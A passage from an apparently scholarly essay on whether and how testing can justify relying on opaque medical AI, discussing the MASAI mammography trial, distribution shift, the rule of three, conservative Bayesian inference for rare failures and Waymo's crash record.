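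Blackman and Veerapen answer that the doctor can still compare her patient with the people whose data the developers used. This helps if the developers publish enough about those people, but it doesn't fully meet the objection. Everyone in the treatment group of a lithium trial gets lithium, so the trial measures the effect of lithium. A model that recommends treatments gives different advice to different patients, so a trial of the model measures the average effect of following all its advice. Suppose that following the advice prevents 30 deaths among 900 patients and causes 10 among another 100. The trial would show 20 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The hospital would then have good reason to adopt the model, but if it could identify the 100 patients, it would have even stronger reason to ignore the model's advice for them.

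Drug trials have a similar weakness, because a drug that helps on average may harm some patients. London could fairly reply that the critic is asking more of models than of drugs.

Unlike a pill, a model's output is a claim about a patient that can be true or false. This difference matters more than the previous one to someone who wants to know whether to believe an output. A drug trial only has to show that taking the pill does more good than harm, because there is no claim to check. A trial of a model may show that patients do better when doctors use it even if most of its alarms are false, because a doctor can follow up a false alarm with a harmless scan. The trial would then justify the hospital in using the model, but not the doctor in believing that a particular patient is ill.

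### Evidence-based medicine and the patient's choice

According to the Validation View, good test results are enough to justify using an opaque model's output, while according to the Explanation View, doctors also need to know why the model produced it. Supporters of both views appeal to evidence-based medicine, in which doctors try to combine the best available research with their own expertise and the patient's values.

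Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, accepts that validation may be enough for some decisions, but argues that it isn't when a doctor and a patient are supposed to decide together. He takes an example from the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, in which an opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer. It puts removing both breasts first and lists the side effects. Her doctor can tell her that the system has an excellent record, but not why this operation is more likely to succeed than the other treatments. Holm thinks that she lacks information she needs for an informed choice.

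To choose between operations, the patient needs to know the likely results of each, such as the chance that the cancer will return and how long she would take to recover. She may not need an account of how the system works. Trials could supply these figures, as could a well-calibrated model that predicted each result separately. A bare ranking of the operations is less useful to her because it also depends on how somebody weighed survival against side effects, and she might weigh them differently. Holm makes a related point about a patient called Hannah, who might reject a treatment because it would end an activity she loves, a choice that no accuracy figure can show to be wrong.

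Developers could therefore meet much of Holm's objection by building models that report the likely outcomes of each option instead of recommending one, even if those models are black boxes. Some of the patient's questions would remain, such as whether the prediction takes her weak heart into account. Her doctor could answer this only in part, by checking whether heart disease is among the model's inputs.

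Evidence-based medicine also requires doctors to appraise evidence critically, and Holm thinks responsible doctors must understand the evidence they rely on. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor can appraise how developers built and tested a black-box model, just as she can appraise a drug trial without knowing the drug's mechanism. This seems right when she is deciding whether to adopt the model, but such an appraisal helps her less when the model produces a surprising output for a particular patient.

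### Accurate models that doctors don't use well

London wrote that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that a blanket preference for accuracy could also be lethal, because patients benefit from an accurate output only if doctors respond to it sensibly. People often reject an algorithm's advice even after they have seen it perform well. They do so most often when they are experts in the subject, have seen the algorithm make a mistake, or find it opaque.

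A simple calculation shows how a less accurate model could be better for patients. Suppose a black-box model is right about 95% of patients, a readable model is right about 90%, and doctors alone are right about 80%. If doctors always follow the readable model but follow the black box only half the time, choosing at random, they will be right about

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 80% = 87.5%

of patients with the black box and 90% with the readable model.

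London can accept this point, since he asks for trials that measure what happens to patients. A trial that compared doctors using the two models would include the effects of their distrust. The remaining disagreement is about what to presume before anyone has run such a trial. London's presumption in favour of accuracy is reasonable when doctors have little chance to override the model, and weaker when the outcome for patients depends on how doctors respond to it.

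Hatherley and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that readable models can often match the accuracy of black boxes, especially when the data consist of meaningful items such as blood pressure or age. Where a readable model is equally accurate, London's argument provides no reason to choose the black box.

In 2023, Hatherley and colleagues wrote that there was no good evidence that even the most accurate medical AI systems improved patients' health. A large Swedish trial has since provided some relevant evidence, but it has not reported whether fewer women died.

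### The MASAI trial

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial compared this practice with a procedure that uses a deep-learning program called Transpara. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to one or the other.

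Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the AI-supported procedure:

1. The program gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of mammograms at each score.
2. One radiologist reads the mammograms that score 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those that score 10.
3. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marks suspicious areas. The radiologist first reads the mammogram without the marks, then with them.
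4. Radiologists call back women whose scores are in the highest 1%, unless the finding is obviously a false alarm.

The researchers first checked whether the procedure was safe, using results from the first 80,033 women. Radiologists with AI support found 244 cancers (6.1 per 1,000 women), and those without it found 203 (5.1 per 1,000). If both procedures detected cancer equally well, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty, so the result was weak evidence that AI support improved detection. It was better evidence that AI support had not reduced detection, even though the radiologists using it did 44.3% fewer readings.

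*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection and workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) added the main outcome, the rate of **interval cancers**. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years. Radiologists missed some of them at screening, and others grew quickly afterwards.

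| | With AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The increase in detection is now too large to attribute to chance. The average number of readings per woman fell from 2.07 to 1.15, and the false alarm rate was about the same in both groups.

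The researchers had decided in advance that the AI-supported procedure would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The procedure therefore passed, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers. The researchers' university, Lund, announces "fewer missed cancer cases" in *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The trial did count fewer, but a difference of 11 cancers among more than 100,000 women could easily be due to chance.

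It is also unclear how much the women gained from the extra detection. Radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers at screening, yet only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Because women were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Most of the extra 76 would therefore presumably have been found at a later screening or never caused any trouble. Earlier detection may save lives, but treating a cancer that would never have caused trouble is unnecessary. The findings of Hernström and colleagues are somewhat reassuring. Of the extra cancers, 53 were invasive, mostly small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 had not spread from where they began, but about half of these were of the most aggressive grade, and there was no increase in the least aggressive grade. Results from later screening rounds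 would give a clearer answer.

### What the trial tested

A radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, so MASAI tested radiologists who worked with a model under a particular set of rules. It does not show how the model would perform alone, or how much of the extra detection came from the risk scores, the marks or the instruction to call back women in the top 1%. The software failed to analyse 342 mammograms in the AI group, which then had standard readings. The researchers rightly still counted these cases in the AI group, since hospitals that adopt the procedure will have software failures too.

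When the program marked part of a mammogram, the radiologist could look at that part and judge for herself whether it showed a tumour. Because she had evidence about the patient besides the program's output, the extra detection is not a clear case of people relying on outputs they can't check.

The sorting of mammograms comes closer. About nine women in ten had one reader instead of two because of a score that nobody could justify in the individual case. The trial gives good evidence that using the score as part of the whole procedure did not lead to a large increase in missed cancers, which is the kind of justification London has in mind. A woman with a low score who asks why only one radiologist looked at her mammogram can learn that women screened this way did at least about as well as women with two readers, but not what in her own mammogram produced the score.

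The radiologists all worked at one hospital unit, most had over five years' experience, and the mammograms came from one make of machine. The program's developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, which gives some reason to expect similar results elsewhere. A larger trial may help to settle whether the results hold more widely. According to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026), Britain's National Health Service has begun recruiting for EDITH, a study that will invite nearly 700,000 women. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will run for three years.

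### Shortcuts and distribution shift

Doctors may learn less about other hospitals from a successful trial of a model than from a successful trial of a drug. Blackman and Veerapen quote researchers who say that people often expect a drug's effects to carry over from trials to ordinary practice, but that a model can do much worse even at another hospital in the same city. A drug acts on the body, which is much the same from place to place, but a model's output depends on data about the body, and those data also depend on the scanner, the staff and the hospital's record-keeping.

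A model may have learned a **shortcut**, an association that holds in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease, as the Covid classifier did when it responded to how patients were positioned. Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for patients who are too ill to leave their beds. Of 100 patients with a lung disease, 80 have portable X-rays, compared with 90 of 900 patients without it. A model that only recognised portable X-rays would have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. At a second hospital, which uses the portable machine for half of all patients whether or not they have the disease, both figures would be 50%, no better than chance.

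A randomised trial at the first hospital would not expose the shortcut, because the shortcut works equally well for patients in both groups. Randomisation makes the groups comparable, but it does not make them resemble patients elsewhere. Ratti and Zuchowski note in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?* that people usually discover shortcuts only when a model starts to make mistakes.

Distribution shift can also make a model less accurate even if the patterns it learned were sensible. Hatherley gives several examples. A hospital may replace its record-keeping software, so that the same facts reach the model in a different format. Wealthier people may move into the area and bring a different mix of diseases. A celebrity may announce that she has a rare condition, prompting many more people with mild symptoms to ask for a test. Ratti and Zuchowski imagine a model that learned to recognise Covid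 partly from loss of smell, a symptom that could become less common as the virus mutates.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model that covered 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and its AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic, the company that made it, had reported. It produced alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of these, or about 12%, involved sepsis. Doctors who responded to every alert would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with the condition.

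The Epic model was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient, so this failure was not due to the kind of complexity that makes deep networks hard to follow. The company did not publish the model's details. Doing so might have helped outsiders spot weaknesses, but they would still have needed data from their own hospitals to find out how many patients the model missed.

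Blackman and Veerapen think that poor results in new places reflect the quality of the model and its training data, and that explaining individual outputs would not fix them. The Epic case partly supports them, since testing revealed the problem. But explanations could still help hospitals anticipate failures. If radiologists knew that a model relied on signs of the portable machine, they would know without a trial that it would do badly at the second hospital.

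### Updates

Developers can retrain a model on newer data to deal with distribution shift, but retraining changes how the model makes predictions, so earlier tests may not apply to the new version even if it keeps the same name. Aspirin tablets, by contrast, contain the same molecule today as they did in earlier trials. If a manufacturer changed the molecule, it would have a new drug and would need new trials.

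The effects of retraining a model can be hard to predict. According to Hatherley, adding new data sometimes makes a model less accurate overall or for its worst-served group of patients. Training on the same data in a different order can produce a noticeably different model. Two hospitals that retrain their copies on their own patients may end up with different models, so the results of a trial at one may not apply to the other.

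Doctors also have to adjust to updates. With experience, they learn when to rely on a model and when to doubt it, but an update can suddenly make these habits wrong. Hatherley cites research in which the joint performance of people and models fell sharply after an update and recovered only once people had learned how the new version behaved. A new version may therefore be more accurate by itself and still lead to worse decisions for a while.

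Trials are too slow to repeat for every update. MASAI's interval-cancer results appeared almost five years after the first women joined the trial, which tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara. A hospital that installs a later version has to decide how far the results still apply. Epic also later revised its sepsis model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients, so the Michigan figures describe an older product.

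Researchers can test a new version of a model, but not a new drug, on data from an old trial. They could run a new version of Transpara on the stored MASAI mammograms, for example, and count how many of the women with cancer would now score below 10 and so have only one reader. If the old and new versions sorted almost all the mammograms alike, the trial would still be good evidence after the update. This check would not show how radiologists respond to the new version's marks, but it would be much quicker than another trial.

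### What the comparison with drugs supports

Ratti and Zuchowski examine how much London's comparison between drug research and machine learning can prove. As they reconstruct it, the two have three features in common: both rely on associations, neither depends on a theory of why the associations hold, and both involve processes that people can't follow. Randomised trials have given reliable results about drugs despite these features, so one might infer that they will do the same for models.

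They compare this with the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid's argument that other planets might have life because they resemble Earth in several ways. Such an inference is only as good as the link between the shared features and the conclusion. Being opaque or lacking a theory does not make something suitable for randomised trials. People learned from experience that trials work for drugs, and they will have to learn whether trials work for models as well.

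Ratti and Zuchowski therefore treat the comparison as a source of ideas about how to test models, not as proof that the same tests will be enough. A similar comparison helped biologists in the 1950s, when the physicist George Gamow suggested treating the relation between DNA and proteins as a code-breaking problem. This gave them new methods to try, even though cells do not encrypt messages.

The idea they take from medicine comes from earlier work by London and Jonathan Kimmelman. A drug by itself is only a chemical. To use it as a treatment, doctors have to know the dose, the timing, which patients should take it and which should not. Drug trials are partly a search for this information. Ratti and Zuchowski want developers to assemble similar information about a model, under three headings:

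| Heading | What developers should state | What this could include for MASAI |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries of reliability | Who can use the model, with what equipment and on what data | Version 1.7.0, one make of mammography machine, women aged 40 to 80, and more than two years' experience for radiologists reading alone |
| Performance | Which measures the developers used, and why | Cancers found, false alarms and interval cancers |
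| Function | What people should use the output for | Deciding whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, and drawing attention to suspicious areas |

A hospital can then compare its own situation with the one in which researchers tested the model. Suppose a clinic has the same software, the same machines and similar patients, but no radiologist reads the mammograms with low scores. MASAI would not support this use, because a radiologist read even the mammograms with the lowest scores.

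The proposal makes London's conditions more precise, but it depends on developers knowing which conditions matter. Doctors know to check a patient's kidneys before prescribing certain drugs because the kidneys remove those drugs from the blood. Developers whose model relies on the portable X-ray machine may not mention it because they don't know that it affects the output. Testing the model in many hospitals makes it more likely that someone will notice its effect, but nobody can test every combination of conditions.

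### Pneumonia and asthma

A model can also be accurate on a properly conducted held-out test but dangerous in its intended use. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could treat those at low risk as outpatients. A neural network was the most accurate. But a second model, made of rules that people could read, had learned from the same data that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The network had probably learned this too.

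Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the patients with asthma had done well because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers decided against the network and chose a less accurate model that they could understand. Rich Caruana, a computer scientist who worked on the project, later made the case famous as an argument for readable models.

London replies that the network correctly predicted patients' risk of dying under the usual care, which really was lower for those with asthma. A hospital could use such predictions to find people who need more than the usual care, but it would be a mistake to use them to decide who needs less. London adds that every patient's outcome depends partly on treatment, so correcting the figure for asthma would leave similar errors for other conditions. He recommends validating a model for the exact decision people will use it to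 make.

He is right about the source of the error, but his remedy would put patients at risk. Suppose that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they receive intensive care, and 20% would die without it. A held-out test would confirm the model's figure of 5%, because the patients with asthma in the test set had intensive care too. A randomised trial in which doctors sent home patients with a low predicted risk could reveal the error, but only after some of them had died. Even then, the trial might not reveal it. If 100 of 1,000 patients had asthma, sending them home would cause about 15 extra deaths. If the model also helped doctors to save 20 other patients, the trial would show five fewer deaths overall, and the hospital might adopt the model.

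Someone who read the rule could see the problem before any patient was at risk. This is a good reason to look inside a model wherever possible, or at least to train a readable model on the same data and check it for suspicious patterns. It doesn't show that hospitals should use the readable model to make decisions, since they could instead correct the data or limit what they use the network for.

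Reading a model can mislead people too. London mentions a system that linked a negative cocaine test to a higher chance of returning to hospital. Nobody would think that avoiding cocaine makes people ill, but a doctor might easily mistake the association for a cause if the test were less familiar. The pneumonia researchers were suspicious of the asthma rule because doctors already knew that asthma is dangerous for these patients. They might have accepted an equally misleading rule about a condition that doctors understood less well.

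## How rare a failure testing can establish

If people can't find a dangerous error by reading a model, they have to find it by testing, and rarer errors take more tests to find. Even the best possible test result, no failures at all, is weak evidence about rare failures.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model makes a harmful error in a share *p* of cases, and testers try it on a random sample of *n* cases. It gets through one case safely with probability 1 − *p*, and through all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who see no failures can reject any value of *p* that would have given a clean record less than a 5% chance. The largest value they can't reject satisfies

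(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the **rule of three**. If the rate were above that bound, the trials would have had at least a 95% chance of producing a failure. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound.

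If ArteraAI Breast had made no mistakes in its 1,271 validation cases, the study would have shown only that it errs on fewer than about one patient in 420. To show that it makes harmful errors on fewer than one patient in 10,000, its developers would need 30,000 patients with known outcomes and no such error. A study of that size is expensive but possible, since the MASAI trial included over 100,000 women. Testing can therefore establish many of the error rates that matter in medicine.

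Aviation has much stricter targets. According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, the most often quoted requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, showing by testing that a system meets this requirement would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 340 years. The target is still reasonable, because even if one system just meets it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

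Bridges have the same problem. To confirm the Eurocode's middle target of about 7.2 failures per 100,000 over 50 years, someone would have to watch about 42,000 similar bridges (3/0.000072) for 50 years and see none of them fail.

### Why testing can't reach the aviation target

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli looked for ways around this arithmetic. They considered a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers with one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for its first failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years, and they can seldom afford more than ten copies.

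Programmers can also fix each bug as it appears and predict future reliability from the trend. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as testers removed six bugs. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that the program would reach the aviation target once 23 bugs had been removed. But each bug takes longer to appear than the last, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in data from a military-style command and control system, where roughly twelve times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long. They add that a fix can introduce a new fault, and ruling that out would take another long test.

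A third idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program, they found that versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everybody, much as some tumours are hard for every radiologist to see.

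Testing can't easily rule out shared failures either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run them for a century and probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed that the versions fail independently, they would think the system was hundreds of times more reliable than it is.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that people use slowly but can test quickly. If a program handles one input a day in use, and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Many medical models fit this exception, because a computer can process a million stored scans much faster than a hospital produces them. But testers also need to know the right answer for each scan, and it may take years to learn whether a patient's cancer returned.

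### What other evidence adds

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by using Bayes' theorem. They showed that someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and then sees it run for *T* hours without failing, should give it a probability of

*T* / (*T* + *t*)

of running for another *t* hours. After 1,000 clean hours, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. To be confident of a million hours after so short a test, an observer has to be confident almost from the start.

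That confidence might come from the developers' past successes. If a team's methods have worked in all *n* of its earlier projects, an observer who started with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that chance is 11/12, or about 92%, which leaves one chance in twelve that the new system misses its target.

Adding a 1,000-hour test to this record adds little confidence. Suppose the new system either meets the one-in-a-billion target or fails once in a million hours. The less reliable system would still pass the test 99.9% of the time, so a pass raises the 92% by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. In general, Littlewood and Strigini found that combining different kinds of evidence justifies more confidence than any one kind alone, but not nearly enough for the highest targets.

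They argued that nobody can know a software system is very reliable until people have used it for a very long time. They didn't claim that such reliability is impossible. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, thought the basic message of their earlier work was still valid. Computers had become fast enough to simulate very long tests, but the doubt was now whether the simulation was realistic and whether the testers could recognise a wrong answer. Requirements had also become stricter. The design for a new British nuclear reactor called for a protection system that would fail at most once in a billion demands, a limit 100 times stricter than the one for an earlier reactor, Sizewell B.

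They also corrected readers who thought the paper had set a fixed limit on what anyone could demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the evidence, and a protection system with a few lines of code differs greatly from air traffic control. In a rewrite, they would put more emphasis on how confident people can be in a claim. They would also treat careful design and proof as evidence that a program may have no faults, rather than that it has a particular low failure rate.

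### What engineers rely on instead

Engineers don't test bridges and aircraft for thousands of years, but they have other reasons to trust them. Littlewood and Strigini discuss most of the reasons in this table. The last column covers whether each reason can also apply to a learned model.

| Source of confidence | In conventional engineering | In a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Physical continuity | A beam that holds twice the expected load will also hold the expected load | Success on a difficult image doesn't guarantee success on one that looks easier to people |
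| Simplicity | Designers keep the parts few and their interactions clear | Training sets millions of numbers that nobody chose individually |
| Small changes | Engineers replace one weak part and keep the rest | Retraining can change the answers to many kinds of case at once |
| Redundancy | Computers with separate casings and power supplies seldom break down together | Models that learned from similar data may fail on the same cases |
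| Proof of parts | Engineers test or analyse each part, then calculate the reliability of the whole | The parts of a network seldom have separate jobs that anyone can specify |

Continuity is the most important property that black-box models lack. Littlewood and Strigini point out that ordinary software lacks it too, because programs tend to fail on particular combinations of inputs rather than under too much of some identifiable stress. But programmers can read ordinary software and sometimes prove that it matches its specification, though such a proof applies only to a description of the program and its surroundings, which may be wrong. A cancer model has no precise specification to check against, because nobody can specify which slides should count as high-risk.

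A learned model can still be part of a system that has these advantages. A hospital could let a black-box model recommend insulin doses but fit the pump with a fixed upper limit. Engineers could check the limit thoroughly, and it would prevent a massive overdose whatever the model recommended, though not a wrong dose below the limit. Driverless cars have similar safeguards, such as a separate subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop. These safeguards are most useful when they can detect danger by simple means. If the subsystem needs another learned model to detect pedestrians, engineers face the same problem with that model.

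An independent backup also reduces how reliable a model needs to be. British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s let designers assume no better than one failure in 10,000 demands from safety-critical software. By the rule of three, testers could support that figure with about 30,000 demands without a failure. A plant that needed greater safety therefore had to have separate protection that didn't rely on the software.

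Engineers can set out all this evidence in a **safety case**, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for a driverless car might claim that it can carry passengers in Phoenix without a driver. Narrower claims would support this one, for instance that the car detects pedestrians at night and stops safely if a computer fails, each with its tests, calculations and assumptions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) explains that one standard for cars covers faulty components and another covers functions that fall short even though nothing is broken. The second usually applies when a learned model misses a pedestrian.

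A reviewer can check the reasoning in a car's safety case step by step even if the car contains a black-box model, though the case doesn't explain how the model reaches each output. Writing the case also requires people to state what they need from the model. This matters because, as the US National Academies point out, even an excellent development process can produce badly flawed software. But a safety case can't supply missing evidence, so if it depends on the model failing less than once in a billion hours, someone still has to justify that number.

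### Conservative Bayesian inference

The best reply to the pessimism of 1993 is that people usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayes' theorem lets them combine that knowledge with the test results, but the usual method requires them to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify probabilities in that much detail, and when failures are very rare, arbitrary details can determine the result.

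**Conservative Bayesian inference** requires an assessor to state only the part of her prior opinion that she can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the system meets its design goal". Many complete prior opinions are consistent with this statement, and she uses the one that gives the least support to the claim she wants to make.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) identifies this worst opinion for tests that produce no failures. It puts 90% of the probability on a failure rate exactly at the design goal and the other 10% on a rate just above the highest acceptable one. Assuming a much higher rate would be less cautious, because the tests would probably have exposed it.

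Suppose a hospital will accept a model that fails on at most one patient in 1,000. The developers aimed for one in 100,000, and an assessor is 90% confident that they succeeded.

1. Before the test, the odds that the model is good enough are 9 to 1. For 95% confidence, they must reach 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply them by 19/9, or about 2.1.
2. If the model fails on one patient in 100,000, it has a 99% chance of getting through 755 patients without a failure. If it fails on just over one in 1,000, the chance is 47%.
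3. Dividing 99% by 47% gives about 2.1, so 755 clean cases are enough.

The rule of three would require about 3,000. In general, if θ is the prior confidence, *g* the design goal and *p* the highest acceptable rate, the number of clean cases needed is about

ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (*p* − *g*).

With a prior confidence of only 10%, the assessor would need about 5,200 cases, more than the rule of three requires. Under this method, no number of cases without a failure can support a claim that the failure rate is below the design goal, because she stated no belief about lower rates.

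The reduction in testing therefore depends on justifying the 90%. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, eight successes in eight similar projects would give 9/10. But someone would have to know that all eight systems had met their goals, and for very strict goals that would take the enormous records the method is supposed to avoid. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers have verified in the ordinary way. This may work for a car with an emergency stop, but it is much harder to see what would justify 90% confidence in a cancer model before anyone has tested it.

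The amount of testing needed can depend heavily on the assessor's prior belief. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) compared an assessor who treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely with a more cautious one. The first needs 4,602 failure-free demands to be 99% sure that the software will handle the next 46. The cautious assessor agrees with the first only on the probability that the failure rate lies in each of three broad ranges. She needs between about 39,000 and 47,000 failure-free demands, depending on where the ranges begin and end.

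If an assessor distinguishes only two ranges of failure probability, then in the worst case one failure reduces her confidence in the lower range to zero, and no number of later successes can restore it. In that case, all her belief in the lower range was belief that the software was perfect, which the failure disproves, and the rest was belief that it nearly always fails. Salako and Muhammad conclude that for very strict targets, the prior belief must strongly influence the result, and that people still need to identify where they can justify such beliefs.

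Their 2026 paper considers a monitor that either lets a driverless car continue or intervenes. Before seeing its record, the assessor is 90% confident that it fails on no more than about one decision in nine billion. If the monitor then fails once, she may need 1,000 times as many further successes when the records show whether it intervened needlessly or missed a danger as when they show only that it failed. In some cases, no number of successes is enough, because she can't rule out that a good monitor would never make that type of error. Even a careful statistical analysis can therefore be dangerously optimistic if the records don't distinguish the types of failure.

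Salako and Muhammad also examined what happens if the assessor isn't certain that successive decisions are independent. Her confidence rises at first as the failure-free record grows, but eventually falls back towards zero, because a very long run without failures may only mean that driving conditions stayed easy.

### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars are a good test of these arguments because they rely on learned models and have driven many miles. The American robotaxi company Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with an estimate of how many human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below come from its published rates and differences.

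| Crashes, whoever was at fault | Waymo | Human drivers, estimated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% fewer |

Chance can't plausibly explain these differences. Waymo's count of three serious crashes has a standard 95% interval of about 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 would be about 85% below the estimate for human drivers. For all injury crashes, the same calculation gives a reduction of at least 79%.

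The comparison could be biased, since Waymo is assessing its own product, though it publishes the data and bases its counts on crash reports that a federal regulator requires. Waymo also raises the human figure for injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that drivers don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the comparison would still show about 74% fewer injury crashes for its cars. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so the cars' advantage over a careful driver is probably smaller. The comparison excludes freeways, the cities have little snow, and Quartz (2026) reports that the cars use only roads the company has mapped in advance.

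Within those limits, this is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. Nobody had to understand how the models work to obtain it, and reading the software could not have provided it. Testing could provide it because injuries are common enough to measure.

Deaths are much rarer. In 2013, the year Zhao and colleagues use, about 1.09 people died per 100 million miles of American driving. At that rate, about three people would die in 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate. The national rate is only a rough comparison, because it includes freeways and country roads.

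Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes, because it considers the mileage too small for a statistical comparison. Its figures imply at most about three, since fatal crashes are part of the serious category. If there were three, the upper bound on the fatal crash rate would be about 2.9 per 100 million miles. So the mileage alone can't show whether the cars kill fewer people than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues cite an estimate from the research organisation RAND that it would take about 5 billion miles to show that driverless cars have a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers.

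Conservative Bayesian inference could change this conclusion, but only with a strong prior belief. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many miles without a death would give 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers:

| Method | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 90% prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than people | 69 million |
| Rule of three | 275 million |
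| 10% prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than people | 476 million |

If none of Waymo's crashes was fatal, its cars have driven almost four times the distance in the first row. But someone would have to justify 90% confidence that they are 100 times safer. One death would also raise the required distance to about 1.6 billion miles by the same method. The increase is so large because the most cautious assessor assumes that a good car would practically never kill anyone.

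Indirect evidence is more encouraging. Many fatal crashes resemble serious non-fatal ones but happen at higher speeds, so a 95% reduction in serious and fatal crashes combined makes a reduction in deaths likely. Waymo also simulated its software in fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Neither kind of evidence rules out a rare failure that is specific to the software and happens without earlier minor crashes as a warning.

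Waymo also combines the crashes from all its software releases, because separate figures would be less precise. This makes the record weaker evidence about the latest version. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death before a software update. The new version needs about 19 million more miles without a death if the assessor is 99% confident that it is at least as safe as the old one, and about 170 million if she is only 80% confident. Waymo earlier reported driving over 4 million miles a week. At that rate, its whole fleet would take most of a year to drive 170 million miles, and the company might well change the software again before then.

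## Whether explanations and written reasoning supply the missing justification

Driving more miles is a slow way to learn whether an updated model is safe, and a validation study can't show whether the breast cancer patient is an exception to its findings. Reasons for individual outputs would help with both problems. Developers have built several tools for extracting reasons from black-box models, and language models also write out their own.

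A rationale can be a report of how an output arose or an argument that the output is correct. A report must be **faithful**, meaning that it identifies what actually drove the output. An argument needs true premises and sound steps, but it doesn't matter where it came from. A colleague who looks for the white patch on the pneumonia patient's X-ray is checking the rationale as an argument.

### A proof from a black box

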